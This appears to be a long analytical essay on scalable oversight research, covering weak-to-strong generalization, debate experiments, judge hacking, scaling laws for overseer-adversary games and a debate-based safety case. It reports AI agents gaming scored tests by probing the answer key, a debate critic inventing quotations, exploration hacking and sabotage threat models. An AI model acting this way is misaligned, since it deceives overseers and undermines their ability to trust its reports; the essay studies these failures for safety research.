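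This difference weakens the successes. It also makes the failures more worrying, because a student that copies errors when copying is hard will probably copy more of them when it is easy. But human errors may also be of a different kind. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and students did far better with some sets than with others. If human errors are unusually hard to predict, the 2023 failures are too pessimistic.

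The other difference is that the students' pretraining data already contained human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the language tasks almost certainly appeared there in some form. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may be things no one has ever written down, which could make it harder to draw out.

This weakens the successes too. The image experiment partly addresses the problem, because its students had never seen a label of any kind in pretraining and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, but it covered only one fairly simple task. This difference doesn't weaken the failures, since poor recovery is more worrying when the pretraining data should have helped.

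So both differences mostly make the experiment easier than the real problem, which puts it closer to Test B, where a failure counts for more than a success. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may make their results too optimistic. Critics usually describe the weak-model caveat as working in the opposite direction.

A failure can still have an ordinary cause, such as a poor training method. One simple change improved the reward modelling results, which suggests that part of the failure there had such a cause. Nobody used the resulting reward models to train another model, though, so the successes weren't tested under the pressure that led to judge exploitation in debate training.

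### The dispute over supervisors' errors

Forum users argued about these results in the replies to *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk. The background was an item on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues there that people who rate an AI system's behaviour make systematic errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too.

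Two commenters did most of the arguing. One, the optimist, pointed out that in the OpenAI experiment stronger students kept improving on labels from the same supervisor, and concluded that learning a supervisor's errors is not an obvious lethality. The other, the pessimist, drew the opposite conclusion from a rough estimate based on the paper's charts:

- The supervisor was right on about 60% of the language questions. The student disagreed with it on a tenth of these, which made the student wrong on 6% of all questions.
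- The supervisor was wrong on the other 40%. The student agreed with it on about 70% of these, which made the student wrong on another 28% of all questions.

The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions, and the pessimist attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to learning the supervisor's errors. On this reading, learned errors were already the main limit on students' performance.

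Another commenter pointed out that the estimate wrongly assumes a student trained on correct answers would have got all of those questions right. The questions a small model gets wrong tend to be hard, and a larger model will miss some of them even when trained on correct labels. When the two models are about the same size, they make very similar mistakes even though the student has little to gain from better labels.

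In the paper, models trained on correct answers averaged 82% on a subset of the language tasks. If the pessimist's student would also have been wrong 18% of the time with correct labels, flawed labels would account for about 16 points of its error (34 minus 18), not 28. This estimate is very rough because it mixes averages over different models and tasks, but nearly half of the student's mistakes would still come from its supervisor.

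More direct evidence also supports the pessimist's basic point. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training on the language tasks, and about 5 points higher on reward modelling.

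The optimist could also cite the finding that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which surprised Burns and colleagues. But this may only mean that larger models know more of the answers. The optimist's claim about steady improvement also fits the language tasks much better than chess, where accuracy levelled off as students grew and may have declined.

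Neither reading shows what a superhuman system would do. The pessimist's claim about the future concerns models that can predict people, but the students were learning from small models they had never practised predicting. The optimist's trend has the same limitation, and Burns and colleagues give that trend as a reason their results may overstate how well the method works.

Another commenter suggested that if developers stop training early enough, stronger students may never get worse on typical tasks, but their performance could stop improving. According to the commenter, whether that happens depends on how fast models learn the task compared with how fast they learn the errors, and on how both speeds change with scale. The commenter set aside models that do badly on purpose.

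### Uneven weighting by critics

The two main commenters also disagreed about an older experiment, in which image classifiers stayed accurate even though researchers had deliberately mislabelled many of their training pictures. The pessimist wrote that this seemed to confirm Yudkowsky's point, because the correct label had always been at least as common as any wrong one, and accuracy fell to about 50% when a wrong label was equally common. The optimist objected that "confirm" was too strong a word, but then called the experiment an easy update against Yudkowsky's point.

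The pessimist added that the mislabelling experiment wasn't very relevant either way, arguing that most experiments in poorly understood fields mainly measure something other than the theory they are supposed to test. That warning is reasonable, but the pessimist had also called the evidence solidly favourable to the pessimistic view after making an estimate from two charts in one paper. The warning applies to that estimate too, for the reason given in the objection about hard questions.

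This is a mild example of the unevenness that critics complain about in proponents. A success on present models was treated as barely relevant, while a failure was treated as solid evidence about future ones. The difference is partly justified, because the mislabelling experiment never made a wrong label more common than the right one and so didn't test the disputed case, whereas the OpenAI students did learn from labels that were simply wrong. Critics also have a reason to count failures more heavily, because the experiments differ from the future case in known ways.

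They don't give critics a reason to dismiss successes entirely. Someone who would be alarmed to see larger students copy more of their supervisors' errors should be at least slightly reassured to see them copy fewer. A critic can answer that small models' mistakes are too unlike human mistakes for the trend to mean much, but that would also make the amount of copying observed in 2023 less informative.

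### Results since 2023

Theoretical work has supported both commenters in part. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can outdo its teacher in a simplified classification problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports significant overfitting to wrong labels, and that simply filtering out those labels can leave the student with poorer questions and make it worse at hard ones.

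The largest improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models predict which chatbot replies people prefer, a task similar to the one with the poorest recovery in 2023. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97.

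This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the methods rather than from a limit on what weak labels can teach. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they also used the test scores to guide their search, which would be impossible on questions without an answer key. Some agents kept whichever random seed scored best, or changed single answers and used the change in score to work out the correct label.

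The best method carried over to mathematics and programming. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on programming. This resembles Burns and colleagues' worry about pretraining data, since the method worked only where the student could already do much of the task. Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the student already knows, so a high PGR doesn't show that students have stopped learning errors from labels in general.

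One of the more successful methods had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences properly, because they asked it to choose A or B in a single word without letting it reason first.

That explanation excuses a failure, but it names a specific fault that another experiment could fix, and it doesn't attribute the failure to a weak model. Wen and colleagues do give that reason for reinforcement learning and learning from examples in the prompt, which mostly failed on the small models but which they say might work on larger ones. They apply the caveat in both directions, warning in the same passage that ideas that succeed on small models might fail on large ones.

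Two members of the 2023 team, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also worked on this study. The 2023 paper said that if its findings were never useful with present models, that would be evidence of being on the wrong track. By that standard, the production result counts somewhat against the method, though one attempt with a known fault is far from showing that the findings are never useful. The follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents work on problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery, so it doesn't test the explanation.

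The optimistic forum commenter narrowed a claim by editing the original comment to say only that supervisors' errors are not an *obvious* lethality, and later agreed that labelling mistakes can and will make some things go wrong. The pessimistic commenter doesn't seem to have withdrawn the estimate of 28 points.

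## How oversight success changes as the capability gap grows

The weak-model caveat applies to one generation of models at a time, so its supporters have to argue for it again with each new one. Measuring how results change with model strength could settle some of these arguments. If debate failed because the debaters were weak, it should work better as models improve, but if it succeeded because the models were weak liars, it should work worse. Distinguishing these predictions requires experiments at more than one capability gap.

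### Rating overseers and adversaries

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such trends in four games between an overseer and an adversary. They used Elo ratings, a measure of skill calculated from wins and losses and best known from chess. The difference between two players' ratings determines each one's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − O) ÷ 400))

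O is the overseer's rating and A is the adversary's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

General Elo is a proxy for a model's overall ability. Engels and colleagues took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Domain Elo is a model's skill at one particular game. Each model has two domain ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving.

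Engels and colleagues expected a model's domain Elo to follow a three-part curve as its general Elo rises. Domain Elo should stay flat while the model is too weak to play the game, rise in a straight line once it can play, and level off when it plays as well as the game allows. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, they fitted only as many parts as the data supported.

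In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct answer. Stronger judges had higher domain ratings, but stronger debaters did not. The team calls this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

The flat line is less reassuring than it looks because the same model argues both sides. A stronger debater makes a better case for both the truth and the lie, and the two effects may cancel out. The judges' rising line is also ambiguous, because a stronger judge probably knows more of the answers before the debate starts. The main results come from 20 TruthfulQA questions, and on another set of questions, BoolQ, the judges' ratings hardly rose.

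### What 51.7% means

The best-known figures from this work are estimates for nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

For debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of success when the final system is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer. If this took a single step, the judge's domain rating would be only about 12 points above the debaters':

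1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−12 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.517

If it took two equally difficult steps, each would have to succeed about 72% of the time.

The other three games involve finding a hidden enemy, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI that is trying to escape. Their estimated success rates at the same gap were between 9% and 14%, all lower than debate's. In every game, the estimated success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

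Debate's lead is due in large part to how the games work. A judge who guesses will be right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore less than two percentage points above chance.

### Extending the lines beyond the tested models

The general ratings of the tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The estimate for a gap of 400 is already an extrapolation. It assumes every model lies on the fitted lines and that the lines continue without flattening. It also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in overseeing one model could make the next step harder.

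The debaters' flat line is the riskiest part to extend. On the curve that Engels and colleagues propose, a line can be flat because models have reached the limit of the game or because they are still too weak to play it properly. If the debaters are already as persuasive as anyone can be, stronger ones will pose no new danger. But the weak-model caveat applies to this success too, and if the debaters haven't yet learned to mislead a judge well, the line could start to rise just beyond the tested range.

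Estimates for very large gaps also changed between versions of the work. A forum summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, put the chance of success in these games near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, whereas in the later paper debate success levels off at about 50%. Success can still fall below 50%, because debaters who systematically mislead a judge can make the judge do worse than guessing.

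Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability and that they only prompted their adversaries to deceive. They ran most of the games in early 2025, so adding newer models would directly test the extrapolation.

### The gap or the judge's own ability

A trend can mislead if researchers plot it against the wrong quantity. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether judge exploitation depends on the gap between the judge and the trained model or on how good the judge is. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in twelve pairings. The judge saw only the problem and the solution, with no debate.

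In one of two comparisons that Wang chose before running them, one judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the trained model, and the other, a better judge, had only 4.9 times as many. Wang called a judge half fooled once it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. If the size gap determined how quickly this happened, the judge with the larger lead should have taken at least as long to reach that point. It took about 26 training steps, while the better judge took about 90.

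The other comparison pointed the same way, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, the reverse of the situation that worries oversight researchers. The results therefore only weakly support the hopeful view that an overseer needs enough ability of its own but doesn't need to nearly match the system. Size was also a poor guide to ability, since judges of similar size from three model families were fooled between 37% and 85% of the time.

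Wang also ran a control for the weak-model caveat, training both models on the answer key. The larger model improved by about five percentage points, so the judges were the reason it didn't improve noticeably under any of them. The smaller model showed no detectable improvement even with the answer key, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to them.

### Scoring whether a protocol rewards the truth

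How experiments measure success matters as much as how they measure strength. Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure, and give the example of a judge who believes whatever a model chooses to say. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would have scored above 90% without providing any oversight.

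They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what a model would earn by arguing for the truth with what it would earn by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log(p) − log(q)

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the model argues for it, and q is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the model argues for that instead. These come from separate conversations, so they need not sum to 1. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The trusting judge assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the ASD is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest.

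Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think earlier comparisons with consultancy are misleading. Beating ordinary consultancy mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. Open consultancy avoids this problem, but its results depend on how honest today's models are, and later models may be more or less honest.

The trial of the benchmark used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. The scores below use a version of the ASD with a maximum of 2.

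| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but its average advantage over consultancy was about seven times its advantage over the judge alone. The judge did much better alone than with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking to the adviser made this judge easier to manipulate.

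They also found that more persuasive models had a higher ASD in debate, which they take as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. But this trend comes from five set-ups built from three models, and it also appeared when the judge read only one argument, so it may have little to do with having an opponent. Extra turns made no difference, which they attribute to easy questions rather than weak models.

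The ASD is an average, so a protocol could score well and still reward a few disastrous lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well, which is close to Barnes's demand for very high reliability.

### What a developer would have to show

None of these scores establishes how well oversight has to work to be sufficient. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to demonstrate before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, and the main danger is that the system sabotages the research. The developer has to defend four claims.

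**Training has taught the system to play debate about as well as possible.** The DeepMind experiment on debate training provides some evidence for this. Kenton and colleagues had versions of their model from different points in training play each other, and neither the proposer nor the critic clearly kept improving after about 40% of training. But training can settle on a strategy that isn't the best one. A model might also deliberately avoid trying some strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The safety argument in the sketch requires a guarantee against this, and according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to provide one.

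**A system that plays this well is almost always honest.** This claim fails if obfuscated arguments win or if judges make systematic errors. Random errors matter less because they should cancel out over many debates. The claim has the most evidence on both sides:

- Elasky and colleagues say that they tested a narrow prerequisite of it, namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The two null results count against the claim.
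- The people who judged debates for Carro and colleagues improved, and groups of people who voted, with more weight for confident members, went from 46% to 65% correct. Groups of model judges showed no significant gain. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one.
- When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer still became more accurate, but the sketch needs both debaters to be honest.

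In the main DeepMind experiment, accuracy under debate levelled off below what training on the answer key achieved, so either debate training had not found the best strategy or the best strategy was not fully honest.

To keep the system honest once the company starts using it, the sketch relies on continuing debate training during use, so that the system never goes long without correction. None of the debate experiments has tested this. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy held up late in training, which is encouraging, but the problems were of the same kind throughout.

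**The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.** The sketch assumes, as a worst case, that every error is a harmful action, so this claim depends on how many harmful actions sabotage would take. A system that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate will make about ten errors, so sabotage would have to take many more than ten harmful actions. At the debate-trained model's 25% error rate on its mathematics problems, the system would make about 250 errors. Evidence for this claim has to come mainly from studying the setting, not from oversight experiments.

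The weak-model caveat is of little use to a developer making this kind of argument. The developer still lacks the evidence if an experiment failed because the models were too weak or succeeded because the adversary was too weak. The sketch also lists what would undermine many of its pieces of evidence. Irving and his co-authors conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Designing tests that count in both directions

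A test is informative whether the protocol passes or fails if a sound protocol will probably pass and an unsound one will probably fail. Suppose a sound protocol has an 80% chance of passing and an unsound one has a 20% chance. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the protocol is sound should move to 80% after a success and to 20% after a failure. Such a test is more balanced than Test A or Test B.

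Researchers can make a test more balanced by stating beforehand what result would count as success and how strong the models must be. For example, they might predict that debate will cut the judge's wrong acceptances by at least a third once the debaters can solve 70% of the problems alone. If the debaters fall short of 70%, the test doesn't count, even if debate does well. If they reach 70% and debate fails, nobody who accepted the prediction can blame weak debaters. Researchers can also use an answer-key control like Wang's to check that the trained model was capable of improving.

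Recchia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and Wang fixed written specifications before each stage. A threshold set in advance can still be badly placed. Wang's strongest judge levelled off just below the half-fooled mark, which made its timing hard to measure, so Wang later added a lower threshold, disclosed the change, and reported both results. For the one judge smaller than its trained model, Wang also wrote in the specification that this pairing could not decide between the two explanations.

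Researchers should predict how much of the benefit will remain at several gap sizes, including the widest. They need to vary the judge and the debaters separately, because otherwise they can't tell whether the gap is too wide or the judge is too weak. The widest gap they test also limits how far anyone should extend the result.

The adversary should be a model trained to win, not one that follows an instruction to lie. The honest side needs the same training, or the test becomes too hard even for a sound protocol. Researchers should also report how often the adversary fools the judge when the honest side doesn't respond.

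Finally, researchers should commit to publishing the result whatever it is, along with any versions they tried and abandoned. Wang published an inconclusive test of ways to predict judge exploitation, and Kenton and colleagues reported the debate formats that failed. Wang's study meets most of these conditions, but its models were very small and its judges had no protocol to help them. A practical next experiment would add a trained critic to a design like Wang's, with larger models and judges weaker than the systems they oversee.
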